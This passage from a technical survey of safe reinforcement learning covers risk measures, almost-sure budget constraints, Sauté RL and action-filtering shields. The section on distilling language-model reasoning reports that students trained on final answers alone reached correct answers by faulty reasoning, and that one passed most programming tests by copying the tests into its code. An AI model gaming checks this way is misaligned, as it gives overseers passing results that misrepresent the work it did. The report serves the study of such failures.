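For $\beta$ near zero it is close to the mean, and larger values emphasise high costs. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the equivalent formula

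$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

which is easier to optimise. Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, takes the smallest value of $\rho_\beta(C) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}$ over all $\beta$, so the user chooses a fraction $\alpha$ instead of $\beta$.

The table applies each measure to a single crossing, where a fall costs 1.

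| Measure | Risk of 0.001 | Risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0017 | 0.0000000017 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 10$ | 0.31 | 0.0000022 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 100$ | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.00000002 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 0.000001 |
| EVaR, $\alpha = 5\%$ | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Worst possible outcome | 1 | 1 |

The worst 5% of crossings consist of the 0.1% that end in a fall and 4.9% that don't, so their average is 0.02. If the tail is 0.1% or smaller, it contains only falls, so CVaR is 1.

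The exponential measure approaches the worst outcome without reaching it. If $M$ is the largest cost that can occur and $q$ is its probability, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ lies between $q e^{\beta M}$ and $e^{\beta M}$, and therefore

$$M - \frac{\log(1/q)}{\beta} \;\le\; \rho_\beta(C) \;\le\; M.$$

The gap closes as $\beta$ grows. Because the gap depends on the logarithm of $q$, a risk a million times smaller requires a $\beta$ only three times as large, whereas a penalty would have to be about a million times as large. Coraluppi and Marcus prove this limit for finite horizons in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They observe that the worst-case objective depends only on whether each probability is zero or nonzero. The support-based rule has the same property by definition.

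When the cost is a single fall, any risk measure short of the worst-case limit depends only on the probability of falling, so bounding it is equivalent to bounding that probability. For instance, requiring the 5% CVaR to be at most 0.01 allows a fall with probability up to 0.0005. Risk measures are more useful when violations vary in size. An agent that spends 25 unsafe steps in every episode has the same average as one that spends 1,000 in one episode out of forty and none in the rest, but their 5% CVaRs are 25 and 500.

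In recent work, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues apply the CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes, weighting each step by how often the policy visits it. This penalises severe individual steps and lets engineers reuse standard learning algorithms. It does not distinguish between the two agents just described, because 2.5% of each agent's steps are unsafe. Their Lagrangian method is exact only under a form of Slater's condition, so it too needs a margin below the limit.

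*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average but takes it under the worst model in a given set. If the chance of a fall may be anything from 0.0005 to 0.002, the constraint uses 0.002. If the set includes a model in which every crossing ends in a fall, the constraint uses 1, as the support-based rule would. Ma and colleagues construct a two-state example in which swapping the maximisation and minimisation changes the answer, so Lagrangian methods lose their usual guarantee in this setting. Their algorithm does not use a Lagrange multiplier.

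### Learning the worst case without probabilities

A program can learn the worst case directly from experience, but Q-learning, the best-known method of learning by trial and error, learns the average. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate a small part of the way towards the sum of the cost just incurred and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Frequent outcomes change the estimate more often than rare ones, so it settles at the average.

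Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the update to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big(Q(s,a),\ c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

If the new target is higher than the estimate, the estimate rises to match it; otherwise it stays the same. The estimates start low, for example at zero, and rise towards the worst-case cost. The update contains no probabilities because the largest of a set of numbers doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. The learner only has to encounter every possible successor, and do so often enough for high costs to reach the estimates for earlier states.

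Suppose a fall has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and someone puts the robot back at Depot after each fall. The estimates stay at zero until the first fall, which sets the value of "cross" to 1. The next time the robot chooses "short", the value of that action rises to 0.99. "Long" stays at zero, so the robot prefers the corridor from then on. With these costs, the states whose worst-case cost is zero are exactly the viability kernel. However, the robot has to fall to learn that it can. This takes 1,000 crossings on average, and about 4,600 crossings are needed for a 99% chance of a fall, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a real ledge.

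The estimates never decrease, so any erroneous increase is permanent. If a sensor wrongly registers a fall in the corridor even once, "long" will look as bad as "short" from then on.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". If the corridor carries even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fall, Heger's robot has no reason to prefer it to the ledge. The paper's method instead multiplies the correction by $1+\kappa$ when an outcome is worse than expected and by $1-\kappa$ when it is better. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. For one crossing of the ledge, the estimate settles at about 0.02 for $\kappa = 0.9$, 0.17 for 0.99 and 0.67 for 0.999, and it approaches the worst case as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

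Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar update for the exponential measure. With $\beta = 1$, an outcome that is 5 worse than expected shifts the estimate about 150 times as much as one that is 5 better. They prove that the estimates converge for undiscounted tasks that eventually end, provided that the values stay finite. This condition can fail even when the average is finite. For example, if a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it waits and has a 90% chance of having to wait another step, its average total penalty is 10, but the exponential measure is infinite for every $\beta$ above 0.105. EVaR remains finite in such tasks, and Su and colleagues learn it by running their update for several values of $\beta$ at once.

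The charge of pessimism is weaker when the worst case applies only to the fall than when it governs everything, including delays and scuffed parcels, because the controller can still maximise its average reward among the allowed actions. Coraluppi and Marcus similarly argue against relying on a single risk parameter, because adjusting $\beta$ does not, in general, trade the average off against the worst case effectively. They propose to minimise the average cost among the policies whose worst possible total cost stays below a given bound.

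## Limits on total damage that hold on every run

Coraluppi and Marcus propose a bound on the worst possible total cost, which suits harm that a system can tolerate a few times. For example, a robot may survive five dents but not six. Forbidding every dent is stricter than the owner needs, while limiting only the average would let some robots collect thirty. The support-based requirement extends to this case by limiting total damage to at most $\Delta$ on every possible run.

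Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study this problem for damage that comes in single units. If $D_t$ is 1 when step $t$ causes damage and 0 otherwise, the policy must earn as much expected reward as it can subject to

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_t D_t \le \Delta\Big) = 1.$$

Requiring total damage to stay within $\Delta$ with probability one is almost-sure safety when $\Delta = 0$. For any $\Delta$, a run that exceeds the limit does so after finitely many steps, so in a finite model "with probability one" again means "on every possible run".

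### Why the current state is not enough

Castellano and colleagues use a game with a single decision. Going left earns 1, causes one unit of damage and leads back to the same decision. Going right ends the game. With a damage limit of $\Delta = 5$, the best policy goes left five times and then right.

A memoryless policy cannot do this because it doesn't track how many times it has gone left. If it goes left with probability $q > 0$, it goes left six times in a row with probability $q^6$. The only memoryless policy that respects the limit always goes right and earns no reward. Under a limit on expected cost, by contrast, memory gives the controller no advantage.

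The controller needs to remember only the remaining damage budget $k$, which starts at $\Delta$ and drops by one with each unit of damage. Any damage at $k = 0$ is a violation. Using the pair $(s,k)$ as the state gives an MDP with $\Delta + 1$ copies of each original state, in which the limit on total damage becomes a requirement that no violation ever occur. The removal rule for the viability kernel then applies unchanged, and a policy that depends only on the current pair can do as well as any other.

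### The smallest sufficient budget

A larger budget never makes a safe action unsafe. Each state and action therefore has a minimal budget $k^*(s,a)$, and the controller may take the action exactly when $k \ge k^*(s,a)$. Let $D(s,a,s')$ be 1 if the move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ can cause damage, and 0 if it cannot. Castellano and colleagues prove that

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a)} \Big[\, D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \,\Big].$$

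As in the removal rule, chance determines the successor and the controller chooses the next action. Apart from discounting, the recursion computes the same worst-case cost that Heger's update learns by trial and error. It depends only on which moves and damages are possible, and Castellano and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to reveal them.

To solve the recursion, a program sets every entry to zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, each entry is the worst damage possible within $n$ steps under the best policy. Starting from zero matters because adding the same constant to every entry of a solution gives another solution, and only the smallest solution is $k^*$.

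Suppose the delivery robot's owner hangs a net under the ledge. A robot that falls gets a dent and lands in the net, and climbing out may cause a second dent.

| State and action | Possible outcomes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, short | Ledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Depot, long | Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, return | Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge, cross | Depot, or Net with a dent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
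| Net, climb | Depot, with or without a dent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Round 4 changes nothing. If the robot must avoid every dent, it may take only the actions with a zero in the last column. With a budget of 1, it must still avoid the ledge, because a fall would leave no budget for the climb. With a budget of 2, it can take the ledge until it first falls, which happens after 1,000 crossings on average. It then has at most one unit left and must take the corridor from then on, even if the climb did no damage.

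Some minimal budgets are infinite. If the only way out of the net were a jerk that might dent the robot and leave it where it was, the entry for that action would have to be at least one more than itself. The rounds would then raise it forever. A finite entry cannot exceed the number of states, so a program can record any larger entry as infinite.

### Exactly five, or five on average

In their experiment, Castellano and colleagues compare the two kinds of limit in the left-or-right game. With $\Delta = 5$, the every-run policy takes exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. For a limit of $c$ on expected damage, they use the memoryless optimal policy. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ does so $p/(1-p)$ times on average, and setting this equal to $c$ gives

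$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For $c = 5$, the policy goes left with probability 5/6. It exceeds 5 units whenever it goes left at least six times, which has probability

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.33.$$

A third of episodes therefore exceed 5 units, and about 3% reach 20 or more. A sixth of episodes end immediately, with no damage and no reward. The average reward is 5 under both policies, so the extra spread under the expected-cost policy does not raise the average reward.

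Lowering $c$ reduces the overruns but also greatly reduces the average reward. To keep the chance of more than 5 units of damage down to 1%, the limit on the average would have to be about 0.87, and the average reward would also fall to 0.87.

Castellano and colleagues also try a version in which going left causes damage only 60% of the time. There, a policy that goes left until it has used up its five units of damage earns at least 5, with an average of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The memoryless policy with $c = 5$ has the same average but a standard deviation of 8.8.

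The comparison is a little unfair to the expected-cost constraint, which permits the erratic policy but doesn't require it. Going left exactly five times also keeps the average cost within the limit of 5 and is just as good by that standard. But the usual algorithms search for memoryless policies, so they would find the erratic one.

### Anytime constraints

Fuel and money don't come in single units, and a controller can sometimes get them back. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow any costs, including negative ones. They require that over $H$ steps

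$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Big) = 1.$$

The words "for every $k$" matter only when costs can be negative. With nonnegative costs the running total never falls, so a limit on the final total is enough. Refuelling a car is an example of a negative cost. If a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a station where it would buy 40, its final total would be 20 litres, which is within the limit of 50, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

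Under a limit on total cost that must hold on every run, a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily bad, even if it knows the time. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 at random, whatever the controller does, and at the second step the controller can take a reward at a cost of 1. With a budget of 1, it can take the reward only if the first step cost 0. A policy that does not remember the first cost must always decline, however large the reward. McMahan and Zhu show that the controller only has to remember the running total of costs. They also show that it never needs to randomise, unlike under a limit on expected cost.

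The optimal value can jump when the damage from an action changes slightly. If taking the prize causes 1.001 units of damage instead of 1, the damage exceeds the limit, so no policy may take the prize. Methods that rely on smooth changes, such as linear programming, therefore do not apply.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the controller takes or leaves one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The problem is therefore hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee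 a policy that is both within budget and close to the best.

The difficulty comes from the number of different running totals. If damage comes in single units, there are at most $H + 1$ totals over $H$ steps, so the problem of Castellano and colleagues stays easy over a fixed horizon. Thirty items with unrelated weights, however, can produce $2^{30}$ totals, about a billion. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is tractable when the number of budgets is fixed and the number of bits in each cost grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size. They add that real computers use fixed precision, so in practice their method always runs in polynomial time. This is true but not very reassuring, as they partly concede, because for 32-bit costs their bound on the number of totals is more than eight billion times the number of steps.

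The approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so the recorded total falls short of the true one by at most $H\ell$. With $\ell = \epsilon/H$, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy for budget $B$ and exceeds $B$ by at most $\epsilon$ on every run. The method is efficient as long as no single cost is enormous compared with the budget. If the budget is fixed, the engineer can run the method with $B - \epsilon$ to keep the true total within $B$, but the reward may be much lower, for instance if the most valuable item weighs exactly $B$.

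In tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximation took 2 seconds for 100 steps with an allowed overrun of 10%. The strict and lenient versions earned similar rewards even in the worst trials, which suggests the hard cases are uncommon among random problems.

In the common case where the controller can always do nothing without using any of its budget, it can stay within the limit by checking only that the remaining budget covers its next action. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) enforces a limit on interventions exactly this way, blocking any that the remaining budget does not cover. It distinguishes such budgets from dangers like collisions or low blood sugar, where doing nothing can also cause harm.

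### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, bring the remaining budget into deep reinforcement learning. The name stands for "safety augmented". Their method adds a variable $z$ to the state, starts it at the budget $d$ and updates it after each safety cost $l$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Dividing by the safety discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the update the same at every step. The agent incurs the ordinary task cost while $z$ is at least zero and an infinite cost once $z$ is negative. The whole change is a wrapper around the simulated environment, so an engineer can use it with any standard learning algorithm.

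Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one. Training cannot use an infinite penalty, so they replace it with a large number $n$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those of the original problem, but for a fixed $n$ the best policy may still accept a small chance of overspending. The smaller that chance is, the larger the penalty needed to rule it out, as with the ledge. Sootla and colleagues say they solve the infinite-penalty problem only approximately.

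The finite-cost condition can also fail when a system has Gaussian noise. The convergence theorem covers such systems, but the noise can often push the total cost past any budget, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has infinite cost, and the theorem about staying within budget does not apply.

Sootla and colleagues tested different values of $n$ on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but some reappeared when $n$ was 10,000 or more, which they attribute to numerical problems.

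In a simpler pendulum task, no test run of a Sauté policy went over budget, while Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization both had runs that did. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but their tests used 100 runs, and a policy with a 3% risk of going over budget on each run would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget, though far fewer than with the other methods.

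The extra variable also makes the budget an input to the policy, so an agent trained on budgets between 5 and 100 can work with any of them afterwards. When Sootla and colleagues removed the variable in the double pendulum task, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused.

Sauté does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, addresses this by changing the budget on a schedule as the agent learns.

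### Budgets that still allow averaging

Keeping track of a budget does not by itself limit every run. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) updates the budget $\delta$ by

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are estimates of the expected future cost before and after the random move. Suppose a free action leads with equal chance to a state that will cost 10 or to one that will cost nothing. With no discounting, $Q$ is 5, so a budget of 5 turns into 10 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. The average cost is within the original budget, but half of the runs cost twice as much. In a deterministic system luck plays no part, and the formula reduces to the simple subtraction that Sauté uses.

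Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected excess of the total cost $C$ over the budget $b$, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - b)]$. A limit of exactly zero would keep the agent within budget with probability one. They use a small positive limit instead, which allows rare overruns but lets the Lagrange multiplier fall again. In a simulated driving task, an agent with an ordinary limit on average cost often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double. With the new constraint, the expected excess was close to zero and the reward was only slightly lower.

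### Distilling a language model's reasoning

*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies a worst-case limit to distillation, in which a small language model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. If training rewards only correct final answers, the student may learn to reach them by bad reasoning. One student had to give the combined length of four 45-inch fish as a percentage of a 300-foot whale's length. It wrongly added the 15 feet of fish to the whale's length before dividing, got 4.76%, and rounded this to the correct answer of 5%.

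The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the teacher on average, but a student can offset one bad step with a lot of predictable text. Zimmer and colleagues instead give each token, or piece of a word, a cost equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to it. They then require the running average of these costs to stay below a limit $d$ at every point in the answer:

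$$\max_{T \ge 1}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t \ \le\ d \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

For $d = -\ln(1/4)$, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities must be at least $1/4$ at every point. Using an average instead of a total avoids penalising long answers.

With a limit of 1, costs of 2 and then 0 break the rule because the average after the first token is 2, but costs of 0 and then 2 pass. Low-cost text can therefore make up for a later mistake but not an earlier one. If the teacher gives each of the first 99 tokens a probability of 90%, the hundredth may have a probability of $10^{-55}$ and still pass under $d = -\ln(1/4)$. The constraint is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

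Sauté would need the teacher to compute the remaining budget at every token, even after training, which would defeat the purpose of a small model. Zimmer and colleagues leave the budget out of the state because a language model already conditions on all the preceding text, which determines the running average. They need the teacher only during training, when an answer that breaks the limit receives a penalty $n$ instead of its reward.

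They prove that, as $n$ tends to infinity, the optimal values converge, and that an optimal policy for the limiting problem satisfies the constraint with probability one if its value is finite. They consider this assumption mild, because it holds if any policy can stay within the limit, and they suggest setting $d$ high enough that most correct answers from an imitation-trained student meet it. A policy that always gave one such answer to each question would have a finite value. But a network that samples from its full output distribution gives every token a nonzero probability. With $d = -\ln(1/4)$, a single opening token breaks the limit if the teacher gives it a probability below 1/4. The value of any such network therefore tends to minus infinity, and the almost-sure guarantee does not cover it.

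In practice, the penalty $n$ for breaking the limit is set to 20, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With these values, a 1% chance of breaking the limit is worth taking if it raises the chance of a rewarded answer by more than 20 percentage points.

The table gives results for a small Qwen model on the MATH benchmark, in percent. GRPO is reinforcement learning on final answers alone. "Sound reasoning" means a correct answer in which a second language model found no error, and "within limit" uses the stricter threshold $-\ln(1/2)$ for all methods.

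| Training | Correct answer | Within limit | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| Average penalty, weight 0.001 | 34.6 | 61.5 | 29.5 |
| Average penalty, weight 0.01 | 32.9 | 78.5 | 29.4 |
| Running-average limit, $-\ln(1/4)$ | 34.9 | 81.3 | 30.0 |

The new method stays much closer to the teacher than GRPO without losing accuracy, but its lead in sound reasoning over the best average penalty is only half a point. On programming problems, GRPO passed 92% of the tests by copying them into its code, and only 1.8% of its answers were sound. The running-average limit raised that share to 34.2%, but an average penalty raised it to 34.0%. The lead may be small partly because the teacher's probabilities are a rough guide to sound reasoning. Across 60,000 answers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.23.

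Nearly all answers met the limit during training, but nothing checks the student's tokens against it afterwards. Students trained with the threshold used in the tests broke the limit in 13%, 37% and 40% of their answers in the three mathematics settings.

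## Shields: filtering an agent's actions

An agent usually learns a limit on damage or cost through training, but it may still break that limit. A shield works outside the agent. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that isn't allowed, so even an untrained agent stays safe as long as the shield's model is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Its shield enforces support-based safety, and most later work tries to relax that requirement so that an agent may take small risks.

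### How the classical shield works

The engineer supplies a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The model lists what can happen after each action but needs no probabilities. Before the agent starts, a program uses the model to compute the viability kernel $K$. From then on, the shield does the following at every step:

1. It receives the current state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$.
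2. It checks whether every possible successor lies in the kernel, that is, whether $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq K$.
3. If so, it passes $a$ on unchanged.
4. If not, it substitutes another action that meets the condition. Every state in the kernel has at least one.

Whenever the delivery robot's agent proposes "short" at Depot, for example, the shield sends "long" to the motors instead.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield replace an unsafe action with any fixed safe action. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then picks the first safe one. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with a Q-learning agent, whose estimates directly show which of the allowed actions is best. A shield can also act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions.

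One example in the 2017 paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow, however rare, would add 6 litres.

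The designer must choose what the agent learns when the shield overrules a proposal during training. If the robot proposes "short" and the shield sends it through the corridor instead, it earns 1. The learning algorithm can credit this reward to "short", which gives the robot no reason to stop proposing it. Or it can record a penalty for "short", which teaches the robot to avoid the ledge without ever visiting it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy never proposes an unsafe action.

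### Two guarantees

The classical shield makes every policy safe, because it lets through only allowed actions. It also doesn't change any safe policy, because a safe policy takes only allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call this second property minimal interference. Together, the two guarantees mean that an agent can learn the best safe policy behind a shield.

Both guarantees are relative to the model, so a shield built from a coarse model may block an action that is harmless in reality. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that each blocked action would, in some environment consistent with the model, make a violation possible no matter what the agent does later.

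In the experiments, a robot in a grid world, a simulated car, a submarine in an Atari game and the water tank all kept to their safety rules when shielded. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. But in these tasks the agent could avoid the dangers completely and still do its job.

### The objection that shields block too much

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) object that a classical shield blocks every action with any chance of later harm, and so may block most actions. In their test on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed only about 2% of the choices made by an agent trained for reward alone. On a drone delivery task, it allowed 16% of a similar agent's choices.

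The figures depend heavily on the agent. On the same drone task, the shield allowed almost 99% of the choices made by an agent trained to be cautious. Without a shield, the reward-seeking agent had a one-in-eight chance of ending in the pit, and its counterpart on the drone task had a 91% chance of failure, so the owner may want a shield to block most of what such agents propose.

The objection is much harder to answer for the corridor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal fall, because the delivery robot's kernel is empty and the shield has no allowed action to substitute. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, argue for relaxing the rule partly because a policy that rules out every violation may not exist. They add that a strict shield can stop an agent from exploring enough to learn its task.

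### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues propose a shield that compares actions with each other. For each action $a$ in state $s$, let $r(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after taking $a$, and let $r^*(s)$ be the smallest of these values. A *δ-shield* allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le r^*(s).$$

Here $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strictness of the comparison, not a limit on the probability of a violation. The shield allows every action at $\delta = 0$, actions up to twice as risky as the safest one at $\delta = 0.5$, and only the safest actions at $\delta = 1$. Since the safest action always passes, the agent always has at least one allowed action, even when the kernel is empty.

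Jansen and colleagues count only violations within the next few steps, ten in their experiments, because the comparison would be useless if every action eventually led to a violation. In the game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the shield improved the agent's average score, but the agent still won no games because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep it from being surrounded.

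In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%. δ-shields can help a great deal, but they do not guarantee that the total risk stays below a chosen limit. Jansen and colleagues concede that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the requirement with high probability.

An example adapted from Heck and colleagues shows how this happens. A robot has to pass through three automatic doors. At each of the first two, it can wait until the door is fully open, which is safe, or squeeze through early, with a 10% chance of being crushed. The third door is faulty and has a 10% chance of crushing the robot whatever the robot does. The owner accepts a total risk of being crushed of at most 20%.

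| Behaviour at the first two doors | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Wait at both | 0.1 |
| Squeeze through one | $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ |
| Squeeze through both | $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$ |

The robot may therefore squeeze through one door but not both. Squeezing has $r = 0.19$ at each door, because the calculation at the first door assumes that the robot will wait at the second, and the calculation at the second leaves out the risk already taken at the first. No value of $\delta$ therefore allows exactly one squeeze. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows both, for a total risk of 0.271, while $\delta = 0.6$ allows neither, although one would have been acceptable. With twenty ordinary doors before the faulty one, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ would let the total risk rise to 0.89.

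The δ-shield also fails to relax the rule in the case that prompted the original objection. If the safest action has no risk, then $r^*(s) = 0$, and the inequality excludes every risky action unless $\delta = 0$. Inside the kernel, the δ-shield is therefore equivalent to the classical shield, and it keeps the delivery robot off the ledge even at $\delta = 0.000001$. In tests by Heck and colleagues, where a risk-free policy always existed, the δ-shield never allowed a risky choice.

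They therefore also tested an additive version, which compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. If it allows any action whose risk is at most 0.001 above the lowest, it lets the robot take the ledge, because one crossing followed by a lifetime in the corridor carries a risk of 0.001. When the robot returns to Depot, the shield does the same calculation and allows the ledge again, so a robot that always proposes "short" eventually falls with probability one.

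### Why no shield can keep both guarantees

The δ-shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Adding memory of those risks helps in the doors example, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

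This example first sets the threshold $\nu$ to 0.5. A robot arrives at a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. On each side it can stop, which is safe, or jump, which destroys it. The five states are the fork, the two sides, a safe end and the wreck.

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jump | stop | 0.5 |
| B | stop | jump | 0.5 |
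| C | jump | jump | 1 |

Policy A meets the threshold, so a shield that leaves safe policies alone must let it jump on the left. A robot following C arrives on the left with the same history and proposes the same action, so the shield must let it jump too. The shield must also let C jump on the right, by the same argument applied to policy B. The shield therefore never alters C, and the robot is certain to be destroyed. Blocking either jump would make C safe, but it would also alter A or B, which were already safe.

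The argument works for other thresholds if most of the risk, or most of the safety, doesn't depend on the robot's choices. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. From the fork, the robot goes left with probability $x$, right with probability $x$, straight to the wreck with probability $\nu - x$, and otherwise to the safe end. Jumping on one side gives a total risk of $\nu$, and jumping on both gives $\nu + x$. With a threshold of 1%, for example, these risks are 1% and 1.5%.

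At a threshold of zero the proof fails, because A and B are no longer safe. The shield can block the jump on the left regardless of what the robot would have done on the right. Support-based safety fails if even one possible run ends in the wreck, and a shield can prevent that run by observing it alone. A probability adds up the risks of many runs, so whether the jump on the left is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done if the coin had fallen the other way. The shield never observes that, because only one run takes place.

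The theorem covers shields that receive the history and the agent's current choice, including the probabilities if the choice is random. A shield that could read the whole policy in advance could add up the risk on both sides and reject only C. But much of a shield's appeal is that it works with an agent whose policy nobody can analyse.

### Guessing what happens on the other branches

A shield with access only to the observed path needs an assumption about how the agent behaves on the other branches. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere off that path, and a *pessimistic* shield by assuming that it behaves as dangerously as possible there.

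The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added. Let $p_k$ be the probability of reaching step $k$ along the observed path, and let $r(s_k, d_k)$ be the lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice $d_k$, which may be random. The total is

$$\sum_k p_k \,\big[\, r(s_k,d_k) - r^*(s_k) \,\big].$$

The shield allows the agent's choices as long as this total is at most $\nu - r^*(s_0)$, the gap between the threshold and the lowest possible risk at the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions.

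At the three doors, the gap is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the first door to decide whether to squeeze through. Its lowest achievable risk is then 0.145, halfway between 0.1 and 0.19. The coin toss adds only 0.045, so the optimistic shield allows it. A robot that squeezes through the first door for certain adds 0.09. Squeezing through the second would add another $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, and the combined increase would exceed the gap, so the shield makes the robot wait and the total risk stays at 0.19.

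The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271. It allows a risky choice only once the robot's choices have brought this worst case down to the threshold of 0.2. The coin toss at the first door lowers the worst case only to 0.2305, so the shield blocks it. If the robot instead waits at the first door with certainty, the worst case drops to 0.19, and the shield then lets the robot squeeze through the second door.

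At the fork, the optimistic shield allows the jump on each side because it assumes that the robot would have stopped on the other, so Policy C passes unaltered. The pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have jumped on the other side, so it blocks both jumps, although the owner would have accepted one. In general, the optimistic shield never alters a safe policy but may pass an unsafe one. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but may alter policies that were already safe. At a threshold of zero, both are identical to the classical shield.

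Between these extremes there are shields that divide the permitted risk among the branches. At the fork, a shield could allow a jump with probability up to $q$ on the left and up to $1 - q$ on the right. The total risk is then at most

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever the agent does. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, meaning that it is safe and that allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. With $q = 1$ the shield allows policy A and blocks B, and with $q = 0$ it does the opposite. With $q = 0.5$ it allows neither, but it lets the robot toss a coin on each side. None of these shields allows everything that another one does, so safety gives no reason to prefer one, and the owner has to decide where the agent should be free to take its risks.

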